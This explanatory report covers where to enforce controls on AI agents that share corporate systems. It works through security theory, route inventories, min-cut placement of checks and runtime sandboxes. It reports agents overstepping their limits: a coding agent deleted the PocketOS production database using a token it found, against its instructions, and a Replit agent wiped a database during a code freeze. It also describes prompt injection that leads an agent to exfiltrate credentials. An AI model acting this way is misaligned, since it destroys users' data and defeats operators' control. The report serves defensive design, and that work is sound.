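# Where to enforce controls when many AI agents share the same systems

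## What an enforcement chokepoint is

An enforcement chokepoint is a place that an action must pass through to take effect, and where a check can stop it. Here, the actions are those of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model. An agent pursues a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface, and picks each step based on the last result. Organisations now let agents from several vendors work on the same code, cloud accounts and databases as their employees and older automation, so someone has to decide where to put the checks on all this activity.

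### One deletion, four places to stop it

Suppose an agent sets out to delete a table from a production database, the one that live customers depend on.

The earliest place to stop the deletion is the agent's runtime, the software around the language model that runs its tool calls and holds its settings and credentials. The model only produces text that proposes a command. The runtime carries out the command, so it can also block it.

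The command then goes to the tool, which here is the database or the cloud service that hosts it. It sometimes passes through a tool gateway, a proxy between agents and tools that authorises and logs each call. Either the gateway or the database can reject the call. Many connections between agents and tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which agents find and call tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

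But the agent can remove the table without contacting the database, by writing a script that runs the next time the company deploys its application. Developers keep a change like this on a branch, a separate line of work on the code, and open a pull request to ask for it to be merged into the main branch. A merge gate (the approvals and automated tests required before a change enters a protected branch) can block the script, and a check at deployment can keep it from running.

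The remaining place to enforce controls is the network edge. Egress control limits which outside destinations a machine or process may contact. An agent whose machine has no route to the database cannot delete anything in it.

A deletion much like this one took place in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Its coding agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent hit a credential mismatch in the staging environment, the copy of the system used for tests, and then used a broadly scoped token to delete the production database. According to Railway, which hosted the data, the agent found the token on the user's machine and sent Railway a single request to delete the storage volume (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The OECD's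 incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the outage that followed at 30 hours.

None of the four places stopped the deletion. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, but it sent the request anyway. Railway's API, the interface that programs use, accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, although Railway's web dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. There was no pull request for a merge gate to check. A network rule strict enough to block the request would probably have cut the machine off from its hosting provider altogether.

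Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its API. Tom's Hardware read this as an admission of some culpability. Another customer had already lost a volume through the same API call on 13 April. A Railway employee explained in the help-forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard.

### Three yardsticks

Coverage, bypass risk and accountability are the terms in which one can compare the four places.

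Coverage is the share of relevant actions that pass through a chokepoint able to judge them. Railway's delay worked as designed for deletions made through the dashboard but covered none made through the API. If every database command passes through a firewall in encrypted form, the firewall still provides no coverage of deletions, because it cannot distinguish them from queries.

Bypass risk is the chance that an action takes effect without passing the check, or that someone or something switches the check off. A written instruction has a very high bypass risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to user Jason Lemkin, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a declared "code and action freeze", wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. By his account, the freeze had been declared, but the agent could still access the database.

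Accountability is how well the records show who acted, on whose authority, and who decided. Railway's API carried out the PocketOS request just as it would have carried out one from a person at a command line or an automated build. The token identified an account, but not the fact that an agent had picked it up from a file.

### The reference monitor

The theory behind chokepoints dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It worried that a user with a legitimate account might write a program to get at other people's secrets. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed building such systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can take the form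 of a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (a file, a device or another program) and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that its subjects can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
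- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

A commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, met none of these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III itself is counted as the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. As evidence of tampering, Anderson cited only the success of a number of penetration exercises.

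Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ring-0 by Default* that rules written in an agent's prompt, the control many people try first, meet none of Anderson's conditions. The developer's rules, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach the same model, which cannot reliably tell them apart, and whatever the model outputs runs by default with the user's full authority. Li and colleagues looked in today's agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, and judged 11 to be present with their protection intact and 65 to be missing. In experiments on three command-line coding agents, they also found access checks in individual tools but none around the process as a whole, so one tool's refusal did not apply to another.

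*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system much closer to what Anderson had in mind. It intercepts a coding agent's system calls (the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system) before the core executes them, so a denied operation never takes effect. A monitor that only observes events can react only after the damage is done. A fixed profile handles the requests its designers could foresee, and a language model decides the rest based on whether each is necessary and safe. Using a language model is hard to reconcile with the third condition, because nobody can test one completely.

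### Complete mediation and least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles and calls one of them, complete mediation, the primary underpinning of the protection system. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The paper also advises designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed.

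Determining whether a system achieves this requires counting. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system with a built-in gateway for agents' tool calls, at first claimed 123 paths from agents to the system, all of them mediated. A rebuilt test then counted 59 paths, of which 43 (73 per cent) were mediated, and the paper withdrew the claim. Even the corrected figure does not measure coverage as defined above, because coverage counts actions, and one unmediated path may carry nearly all of them or hardly any.

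Least privilege, another of the eight, is the principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, or to a single environment within it, but PocketOS's token gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right scope obvious, and that the easiest path through it produced a token with more access than the work required. If the token had covered only the staging environment, the agent could have made the same mistake without destroying the production volume.

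Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access unless it had been explicitly permitted, because mistakes are then easier to notice. An error in a list of permitted actions blocks something legitimate and a user soon complains, whereas an error in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. Agents can reach the same result by many different commands, so a list of forbidden ones will nearly always be incomplete.

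They also considered how to find out whether someone named O'Hara could access file X. This requires checking O'Hara's current access, then whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. An agent has the same kind of indirect access if it can edit its runtime's settings or the file that defines the tests at the merge gate, and much of the bypass risk in real systems comes from such access.

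*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains why agents make least privilege and complete mediation harder to apply. Least privilege depends on knowing what a job needs, but a user gives an agent a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. Two ways of producing the same report may require different records and outside services. Complete mediation is difficult because a single action may have effects across tools, other agents and external services. The paper distinguishes *authority*, the whole range of resources and effects open to someone, from a *permission*, which allows one specific operation, and calls for a fresh decision at every trust boundary. Permission to read a set of records does not include permission to send them to a hosted service for processing or to pass the draft report to another agent for review.

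### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A check can work as designed and still allow the wrong action if it examines the wrong party's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, from the timesharing company Tymshare. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because it checked the compiler's permission rather than the user's, and the billing information was lost.

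Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's rights, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. Extra rules about file names would only have moved the problem. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they held one themselves.

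Put an agent with an administrator's credential in the compiler's place and little changes. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. The agent is a confused deputy when

(user, salary database) ∉ R, but (agent, salary database) ∈ R.

A database that checks only the second pair will answer the query.

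Prompt injection is a modern case of the same fault. Someone plants text in material an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model treats it as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues class this as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the authority of the person it works for. Unlike the Tymshare user, the attacker doesn't need an account. Valenzuela's *The Agent Identity Problem* describes a vendor contract with hidden text that directs the agent to collect credentials and send them outside the company. The employee receives a normal summary of the contract, and the security team gets no alert.

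Better models or better prompts do not eliminate the problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attacks succeeded about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4. That model is several generations old, so the figure should not be applied to current ones. The review's broader finding is less tied to a particular model: training models to give trusted instructions more weight reduces the risk without eliminating it, because the weakness is architectural. Anyone placing a chokepoint should therefore assume that some agent will at some point attempt an action that nobody in the organisation wanted.

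### Zero-trust architecture

Anderson was writing about one computer. For a whole organisation's systems, the usual reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as SP 800-207. Under zero trust, network location alone confers no trust, so a request from inside the head office has to meet the same requirements as one from outside. Traditional networks had a strong perimeter but gave broad access to anyone who had logged in inside it, so an intruder who got through could move around with little hindrance.

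The architecture separates deciding from enforcing. A policy decision point applies the rules to each request, and a policy enforcement point allows or blocks the request accordingly. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which grants or denies access and logs the result, and a policy administrator, which instructs the enforcement point to open or close the connection. The separation is useful wherever there are many kinds of actors, because one set of rules can govern enforcement points in many places.

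The area beyond an enforcement point is an "implicit trust zone". Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where passengers, crew and staff mingle and are all trusted because they have passed through the same checkpoint. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people once they are past it, so Rose and colleagues recommend keeping the zone as small as possible and moving enforcement close to the resource.

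They describe four ways of deploying the architecture, which differ in what they demand of the device a request comes from. (A "device agent" in this context is a piece of connection software on a laptop and has nothing to do with AI.)

| Variant | Where enforcement happens | What it requires of the actor's device | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device agent with gateway | On the device and in a gateway directly in front of each resource | A managed device, normally one the organisation issued, with the connection software installed | Traffic that the software does not direct to a gateway |
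| Enclave gateway | At the boundary of a group of resources, such as a data centre | Usually the same software and device management | What happens between resources behind the gateway, which may be unable to protect each one individually |
| Resource portal | In one portal that receives all requests | No installed software | The state of the device between connections, and much of it during them |
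| Application sandbox | In a service that accepts requests only from approved applications in isolated compartments | Virtual machines, containers or similar compartments, which the organisation must maintain on every device | Much of the rest of the device |

In the device-agent variant, the device check establishes that the laptop is in good condition. A coding agent running on that laptop benefits from this assurance even though the check did not examine the agent itself. The sandbox is the only variant designed to distinguish between programs on the same machine, so it is the closest match for a coding agent in a container. A portal suits an agent that runs in its vendor's cloud, where the customer can't install anything, but it tells the customer very little about the machine the agent runs on.

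In all four variants, the enforcement point also opens, monitors and closes connections, and it grants access session by session. This limit matters more for agents than it did for office workers. Within one session, an agent might read a table a thousand times and then delete it. Rose and colleagues do call for least privilege and for rules about particular actions, but a component near the database has to understand the commands well enough to apply those rules.

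Building all this takes effort even without agents. NIST's later practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues), grew out of four years of work with 24 industry partners on 19 example systems. In *19 ways to build zero trust*, Brian Soby of the security company AppOmni told Help Net Security that having multiple decision and enforcement points had always been one of the challenges in practice.

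### What changes with agents from many vendors

Zero trust is hard to apply to agents in practice, even though Rose and colleagues count applications and other non-human entities among the subjects that request access. This is partly because of who owns the machines the agents run on. The device-agent variant works when a single organisation can install and configure software on every machine involved. A company with agents from several vendors may have some on employees' laptops and others in the vendors' own clouds, each with separate settings and logs, and a rule in one vendor's runtime does not bind another vendor's product. A check that applies to all the agents has to sit at a point they all pass through, where it will usually have less information about what each agent was asked to do. Many companies could not list their agents. Valenzuela cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in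 which only 21 per cent of organisations kept a real-time inventory.

Accounts are a further difficulty, because an agent that works with an employee's token is indistinguishable from the employee in the access log. The two are one *principal*, Saltzer and Schroeder's term for the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability. Valenzuela points out that the usual zero-trust checks on user, device and source can then all pass while the agent does something its user never intended. Anderson's reference monitor presupposes positive identification of all users at all times but does not provide it. Giving agents their own identities, for which standards are emerging, would help, but it would not settle whose authority an action rests on. Surapani and colleagues observe that the actor that chooses the action, the user who requested the task, the runtime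 that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may be four different parties. A useful record therefore has to preserve the delegation chain, which is the sequence of people and agents through which the authority passed.

Agents also differ from conventional distributed systems in when their actions are decided. In a conventional system, Zhou and Zhang note, programmers fix in the code which component may call which, and a reviewer can read that code before it runs. An agent chooses its sequence of calls while it works, based on text that mixes instructions with outside material. Reviewing the agent in advance therefore reveals rather little about what it will do in a particular run, so each concrete action has to be checked. Surapani and colleagues would do this at the moment of the tool call, and Valenzuela likewise wants an enforcement point between every agent and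 its tools. A check there is sound provided the agent has no other way to reach the resource. The PocketOS agent had a token from a file and an API that accepted it, so a gateway in front of its approved tools would not have stopped a request that never went through them.

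## Listing every route from an agent to a shared system

A list of approved tools would not have included the route that the PocketOS agent took. Anyone placing checks needs a wider list, which starts with the actors, the shared resources and the credentials that connect them, and ends with every route by which an action can take effect.

### Actors, resources and credentials

The actors are employees, agents, bots, scheduled scripts and build jobs. Agents are the hardest to count. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), a survey with 418 responses, found that 82 per cent of respondents had discovered agents they did not know about in the past year, although 68 per cent had high confidence in their visibility. A search can sensibly start where the unknown agents turned up most often: internal automation and scripting environments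 (51 per cent), language-model platforms and their custom assistants and plug-ins (47 per cent), business software with built-in automation (40 per cent), and workflows that developers had made for themselves (40 per cent).

Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for that survey and helped write the questions. Most 2026 figures on this subject also come from vendors, so their direction is more reliable than their exact size. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on another vendor survey, which Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran for the security company Cequence. Of its 202 respondents, 47 per cent lacked a reliable inventory.

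Scanning laptops is of limited help in finding agents. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that network monitoring shows an encrypted connection but not the program that opened it, and that a software inventory lists installed products, whereas an agent can be a script of a few dozen lines with no installer. Behaviour alone is also an unreliable guide, because installing an ordinary software package involves contacting an outside server and running a series of commands, so it can look just like an agent at work. Canale and Soulis tested their detector on 12 synthetic agents and on copies of the same programs that contacted a non-AI service instead. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every copy. The detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged no copies and found every agent in most runs, but it caught an agent that ran intermittently in only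 about one scan in three. This was a small test on one workstation, so it is better evidence of the kinds of blind spot than of how often they occur.

Agents' configuration files are a useful supplement because, even when an agent isn't running, they show which MCP servers it can call. Some of these files are in the user's profile and others are in individual project folders, but the version of the detector that Canale and Soulis tested read only those in the profile.

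The inventory also has to include agents that nobody uses any more. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from the vendor Arrakis Security on thousands of agents in its customers' production systems. About 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their credentials and connections. Some of them may run only once every three months, but about a quarter of the dormant agents would still start in response to an unsigned web request from outside the organisation.

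Resources are easier to list, because somebody usually pays for them. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) gives the share of organisations whose agents work with each kind: internal applications or APIs (56 per cent), online business software (49), cloud infrastructure (44), data platforms (37) and development pipelines (35). A pipeline belongs on the list twice, because it is a resource and also holds credentials for other resources.

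For credentials, it helps to start at the resource and work backwards. The owner of a database can list the accounts and keys it accepts without knowing which agents exist, then ask where copies of each one are stored. This would have been the quickest way to find the PocketOS token. Each entry should include what the credential permits, when it expires and who shares it. Pogorelec reports that 19 per cent of the agents in the Arrakis data used keys or tokens that never expired and were stored in the agents' own configurations.

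Estimates of how many organisations let agents share credentials vary widely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey for the identity vendor Aembit, found that 43 per cent of organisations relied on shared service accounts for agents and that 31 per cent let agents work under people's identities. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* puts shared credentials or broad service accounts at 21 per cent, and in the EMA survey only 3 per cent said that their agents shared or inherited credentials. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. The answers in the Aembit survey add up to more than 100 per cent, so an organisation with a single shared account could be among the 43 per cent, while EMA seems to have asked which one policy applied to all agents. The looser definition, which counts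 any sharing, is the right one for an inventory because one shared key is enough to open a route.

### Tracing the routes

A route is a chain of steps from an actor to a change in a resource. One application can have several routes. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, a remote connector in the Claude desktop application connects from Anthropic's cloud, not the user's computer. A local MCP server in the same application uses the computer's own network. A firewall between the computer and the internet can therefore block the local server's traffic but not the remote connector's. If the remote connector uses a fixed API key, everyone who uses the connector gets that key's access.

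Agents that run entirely in a vendor's cloud leave even less to find on company equipment. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports telemetry from the vendor Nudge Security showing that, among organisations with any such agents, the median had seven, and more than half had them on two or more platforms. Many of the connections are OAuth grants, the permissions an employee gives by clicking "allow". Data then moves between cloud services without crossing the corporate network, and the grant lasts until someone revokes it. A company can find these routes in the administration console of each connected service, which has its own list of permissions.

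Test pipelines create a route that is easy to overlook. Many run the code in a pull request before anyone has approved it. If the pipeline holds a password for a live database, that code can change the database without reaching the main branch.

Other routes pass through a second agent. Pogorelec notes that an agent can hand a task to another agent that runs under its own credentials, and receive the output without any transfer of permissions. A list of what each agent can reach directly will omit these routes.

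Some routes don't exist until an agent creates them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a small function to send email directly, bypassing the email tool its employer controls. A list of tools can therefore go out of date during a single task. The new function still needs a credential and a network path, and those change less often, so a list that records routes by credential and network path stays accurate for longer.

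### An invented firm

The example figures from here on come from an invented firm. The firm has 40 engineers, agents from three vendors and one bot that proposes updates to the outside software the firm's code depends on. The agents and the bot take 10,000 actions a week, counting each pull request as one action regardless of what it later triggers. The database and the tool gateway in front of it are inside the firm's network. The code host and the cloud provider are outside, and all traffic to them from laptops and build machines crosses the network edge.

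| Route in the invented firm | Actions a week | Chokepoints on the route | Harm weight per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 600 | Network edge, merge gate | 5 |
| Cloud commands | 400 | Network edge | 50 |
| Database calls through the gateway | 5,000 | Tool gateway | 1 |
| Direct database calls | 1,000 | None | 1 |
| Outside web calls | 2,500 | Network edge | 1 |
| Vendor-hosted agents on connected services | 500 | None | 2 |

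The harm weights are the firm's rough guesses at how much damage a bad action of each kind would do, relative to a bad database call.

### Chokepoints as a cut in a graph

The inventory is a graph. Its points are the actors, resources and intermediate systems, and a link joins two points if an action can pass from one to the other. A set of chokepoint links is complete, or a "cut" in mathematical terms, if removing them all leaves no route from the actor to the resource.

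Each link in the routes from one coding agent to the invented firm's database has a cost in engineer-days a month. This cost includes both the money spent on a control and the inconvenience it causes, such as downtime or extra complexity. *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022) counted both when it chose controls for an industrial system.

| Link | How the firm would check or close it | Cost |
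|---|---|---|
| Agent to gateway | Rules in each vendor's runtime | 6 |
| Gateway to database | Rules in the gateway | 2 |
| Agent to database | Remove the stored passwords | 1 |
| Agent to pull request | Review every pull request before the code host accepts it | 9 |
| Pull request to test pipeline | Hold every test run for approval | 4 |
| Test pipeline to database | Give the pipeline a password for a test copy only | 2 |
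| Pull request to deployment | Merge gate | 3 |
| Deployment to database | Inspect the database changes in each deployment | 5 |

We can find the cheapest cut by treating each link as a pipe whose capacity is its cost, then sending as much water as possible from the agent to the database. The gateway route carries 2 units, the limit of its narrower pipe. The direct link carries 1, the test pipeline 2, and deployment 3, for a total of 8. Four pipes are now full: gateway to database, agent to database, test pipeline to database, and pull request to deployment. Closing these four stops all the flow at a cost of 8. No cut can be cheaper, because any cut has to stop all 8 units and a pipe never carries more than its cost. In every such graph, the largest flow equals the cost of the cheapest cut.

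The resulting checks are spread across several places. Closing every link that leaves the agent would cost 16, and closing every link that enters the database 10. The smallest set that works has three checks (the gateway's rules, the stored passwords and a review of every pull request), but it would cost 12.

The method assumes that each control closes one link, so it can miss savings from a control that closes several. Suppose the firm can instead set the database to accept connections only from the gateway and the deployment machine, at a cost of 2. This closes both the agent's direct link and the test pipeline's link. Closing them separately costs 3, so the total falls to 7.

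*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) works out how much harder this makes the problem. Its system is designed to contain a fault that has already spread among running agents, so it judges controls mainly by how much healthy work they interrupt, and counts only those that can take effect before the harm does. The paper shows that when one control may close links in many places, the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. If every control acts at a single point, and the controls at that point either nest inside one another or don't overlap, one flow calculation is enough. If a few controls break this rule, one can run the calculation once for each combination of using or not using them. That takes two runs for the invented firm's single exception, and 4,096 for the 12 exceptions that *Airlock* allows before it switches to a different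 solver.

Few organisations will need the exact optimum. In 54 test runs with faults, Zhan and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which picks controls by cost per link closed. Both methods stopped every harmful action after the alert and kept a median of 100 per cent of healthy work. A link missing from the graph is a worse problem than a slightly suboptimal cut, because a cut of an incomplete graph may leave the real route open.

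A cut also treats every check as perfect. *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* is more realistic here because its controls make an attack less likely to pass along a link, rather than removing the link.

### Coverage by count and by harm

A chokepoint can cover only the actions that reach it. In the invented firm, 50 per cent of actions pass through the gateway, 6 per cent through the merge gate and 35 per cent through the network edge, which carries pull requests, cloud commands and web calls. These shares add up to 91 per cent, but that total counts pull requests twice, because they cross the network edge on their way to the merge gate. Together, the three chokepoints receive 8,500 different actions, or 85 per cent of the total.

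If the firm removes the direct database credentials and the same work moves to the gateway, the total rises to 95 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent is the work of vendor-hosted agents. (The merge-gate figure also assumes that the test pipeline has no password for the live database, because otherwise a pull request could do its damage before it reached the gate.)

Counting actions gives a database query the same weight as the deletion of a cloud account. Multiplying each count by its harm weight gives a total of 32,500. The 400 cloud commands make up 20,000 of that, or 62 per cent.

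| Chokepoint in the invented firm | Share of actions | Share weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | 50% | 15% |
| Merge gate | 6% | 9% |
| Network edge | 35% | 78% |
| All three together | 85% | 94% |
| All three, without direct database credentials | 95% | 97% |

The gateway drops from the busiest chokepoint to a minor one, and the edge now looks like the best place to invest. Much of this depends on one guess, the weight of 50 for cloud commands. With a weight of 10, their share would be 24 per cent, less than the 30 per cent for database calls through the gateway. An organisation that uses such weights should at least try a second set before it spends money based on the result.

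### Passing through a check and being judged by it

The edge's 78 per cent is also misleading because a command that lists the firm's cloud servers and one that deletes them go to the same address. An edge that can read only the destination has to allow both or block both. The destination may be enough for web calls, where the rule is often just a list of permitted sites, but it is almost no help in deciding which cloud commands to allow.

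Excluding cloud commands, the three chokepoints can check 8,100 actions, which is still 81 per cent by count but only 32 per cent when weighted by harm. Removing the direct database credentials would raise the weighted figure to 35 per cent, while adding a check that can read cloud commands would raise it to 94 per cent. This invented firm would therefore benefit more from adding the check, even though cloud commands make up only 4 per cent of its actions and already pass through a chokepoint.

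Sometimes even a check that can read everything about an action lacks what it needs to judge it. Suppose an agent in the invented firm reads customer records through the gateway and then sends them to a website through the edge. The query is permitted, and so is the website. Kaptein and colleagues argue that many of the violations organisations care about have this form: they lie in the sequence, and no inspection of either step alone will reveal them. They write a rule as a function

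π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where A is the agent's identity, P the steps it has taken so far, s\* the step it proposes to take next, and Σ a record shared across all agents, such as which of them have accessed which kinds of data. The result is the probability that the next step would break the rule. Ordinary access control is a special case that usually considers only the agent and the type of action.

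One of their example rules applies when a step would send data outside. It divides the highest sensitivity level touched so far by the maximum level, so an agent that has read level-4 data on a scale of 5 scores 0.8. An engine combines the scores of several rules as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

Scores of 0.8 and 0.5 combine to give 0.9. Ten rules that each return 0.1 combine to give 0.65, so a long rulebook may stop actions that no single rule would have stopped. In the hypothetical firm, none of this would work unless the gateway and the edge reported to the same policy decision point, because each handles only half of the sequence.

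The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It describes one implementation, from Kyvvu, a company where two of the paper's authors work. Kyvvu's scores indicate severity, and nobody has yet calibrated them against real violation rates, so they are not yet the probabilities that the formula uses.

### Checking before an action or reading the log afterwards

Kaptein and colleagues regard when to check an agent's actions as the most consequential choice in building such a system. An engine that evaluates an action before it runs can prevent a violation, while one that evaluates logs afterwards can only detect it. Detection helps with audits and investigations but doesn't restore a deleted table. They treat reviewing logs as a fallback, but it is the only option when an organisation doesn't control the environment the agent runs in, as with an outside agent service that provides logs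 but no way to intercept actions.

The invented firm's 500 vendor-hosted actions are in this position. The firm can limit in advance what each connection may do, but it can inspect individual actions only after they happen. By the firm's own weights, these actions account for 3 per cent of the potential harm, which it might reasonably accept. If one of the connected services held the firm's payroll, the weight of 2 would be far too low.

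Many organisations don't check an agent's authorisation before it acts, even where they could. In the EMA survey that Mascellino describes, 34.2 per cent evaluated authorisation at the time of the action, and the others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Token Security, 38 per cent of respondents require human approval when an agent exceeds its scope, 24 per cent require a log entry and 11 per cent block the action automatically.

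The inventory should therefore record, for each route, whether a check happens before the action, afterwards or not at all, and whether the agent could skip it. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary if the agent itself calls the policy engine and may fail to do so, and enforced if no action can run without passing through the engine. Kyvvu's agents call the engine before each step, so its checks count as enforced only if the surrounding software prevents an agent from proceeding without the call. An agent that can run code may start a new process or contact an API directly, where the engine cannot check its actions. Kaptein and colleagues leave this problem open, but for high-risk uses they recommend restricting the agent's ability to run code or confining it to a sandbox.

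## Controls placed on each agent

The agent runtime is the earliest place to stop an action and has the most information about it. It holds the user's request, the files the agent has read and the exact call the model proposes, whereas a database receives only the call. Controls in the runtime range from an instruction in the prompt to a sandbox that the operating system enforces. They differ mainly in whether they still work when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

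### Instructions, rules and approvals

An instruction works only if the model follows it. Anthropic states in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that text in a prompt or a project's instruction file influences what the model tries to do, but not what the program allows. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, which covers one of Cursor's own agents, likewise advises administrators to keep written team rules few and short, and to use a different feature for enforcement. Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of bad attempts. But if a team responds to a mistake only by adding a line to the instructions, the same mistake can happen again.

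The runtime itself applies permission rules, regardless of what the model has read. Claude Code first checks the rules that deny a call, then those that ask the user about it, then those that allow it. The first match decides, so a narrow permission can't create an exception to a broad ban. A rule about a shell command compares text, and there is usually more than one way to start the same program, so Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Denying the shell tool altogether is more reliable, because the runtime then withholds the tool from the model, but it also removes much of what makes a coding agent useful.

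Approval prompts leave the decision to a person, but NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people who receive too many requests get used to clicking "allow" to keep the work moving. Some vendors now let a second model answer routine requests. When OpenAI runs its own coding agent, Codex, a reviewing agent receives the planned action and the recent context, and can approve low-risk requests, or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised (OpenAI, 2026). This control doesn't rely on the working model to obey instructions, but it does rely on the judgement of the reviewing model, which also reads any text planted in the recent context.

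A pre-call hook is a script that the runtime runs before a tool call and that can block it. Because the hook is an ordinary program, it can apply the organisation's own logic. Hooks in several vendors' agents could also query the same policy decision point, which is probably the closest an organisation can get to a common rule when controls are placed on each agent. However, a hook runs only for the calls it is registered for, and somebody has to install it. Codex enforces the central hook configuration, but according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration* it does not distribute the scripts, so the organisation must deliver them with its own device-management software.

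### Sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox limits the files, network destinations and system functions that a process and any processes it starts can use. The sandbox checks access when a process tries to open a file or a connection, so the wording of the command makes no difference. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for restrictions that must hold regardless of how the model writes a command.

The protection a sandbox gives depends on what it encloses, how its network access is configured, and which commands are exempt. The local sandboxes that GitHub (2026) previewed for its Copilot agent in June covered only the shell commands that Copilot started. In Codex, network access and the proxy that filters it have separate switches, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that turning on network access without the proxy gives the agent unrestricted outbound access. OpenAI's own deployment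 lets some routine commands, such as those that list pull requests, run outside the sandbox without approval, and its rules file records a justification for each.

A sandbox could have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but only if it hid the file that held the token or blocked the connection to Railway.

### Central settings in four coding agents

Controls that each developer can switch off are at high risk of being bypassed, so vendors let administrators lock some of them centrally. The table draws on Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*, Cursor's *Enterprise* and OpenAI's guide, as they stood between June and November 2026. SpaceX has since renamed Cursor's coding tool to Grok Build. In "bypass mode", the agent acts without asking for approval.

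| Agent | What an administrator can fix centrally | A documented limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission rules, bypass mode, hooks, MCP servers, the sandbox's files and network domains | Settings stored on a laptop do not reach sessions in Anthropic's cloud |
| Codex | Approval and sandbox modes, command rules, unreadable files, hooks, MCP servers, network domains | On Windows, a ban on reading a file binds the agent's file tools but not the shell commands it runs |
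| GitHub Copilot | Plugins and where they come from, bypass mode, the sandbox's file and network access | If the administrator distributes settings as files, a machine without the file is unrestricted |
| Cursor | Sandbox mode, automatic running of commands, network access, hooks, MCP servers, blocked repositories | Only the Enterprise plan can enforce the sandbox across an organisation |

In September, GitHub (2026) announced central sandbox policies for Copilot in JetBrains editors. Restrictions in these policies override the user's own settings.

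The four products offer similar controls, but an administrator has to write each rule separately for each product. For example, Claude Code and Copilot both read a ban on bypass mode from a file called managed-settings.json, under a key with the same name, but they look for the file in different places. Codex has no such key, so the administrator instead lists the approval policies users may choose.

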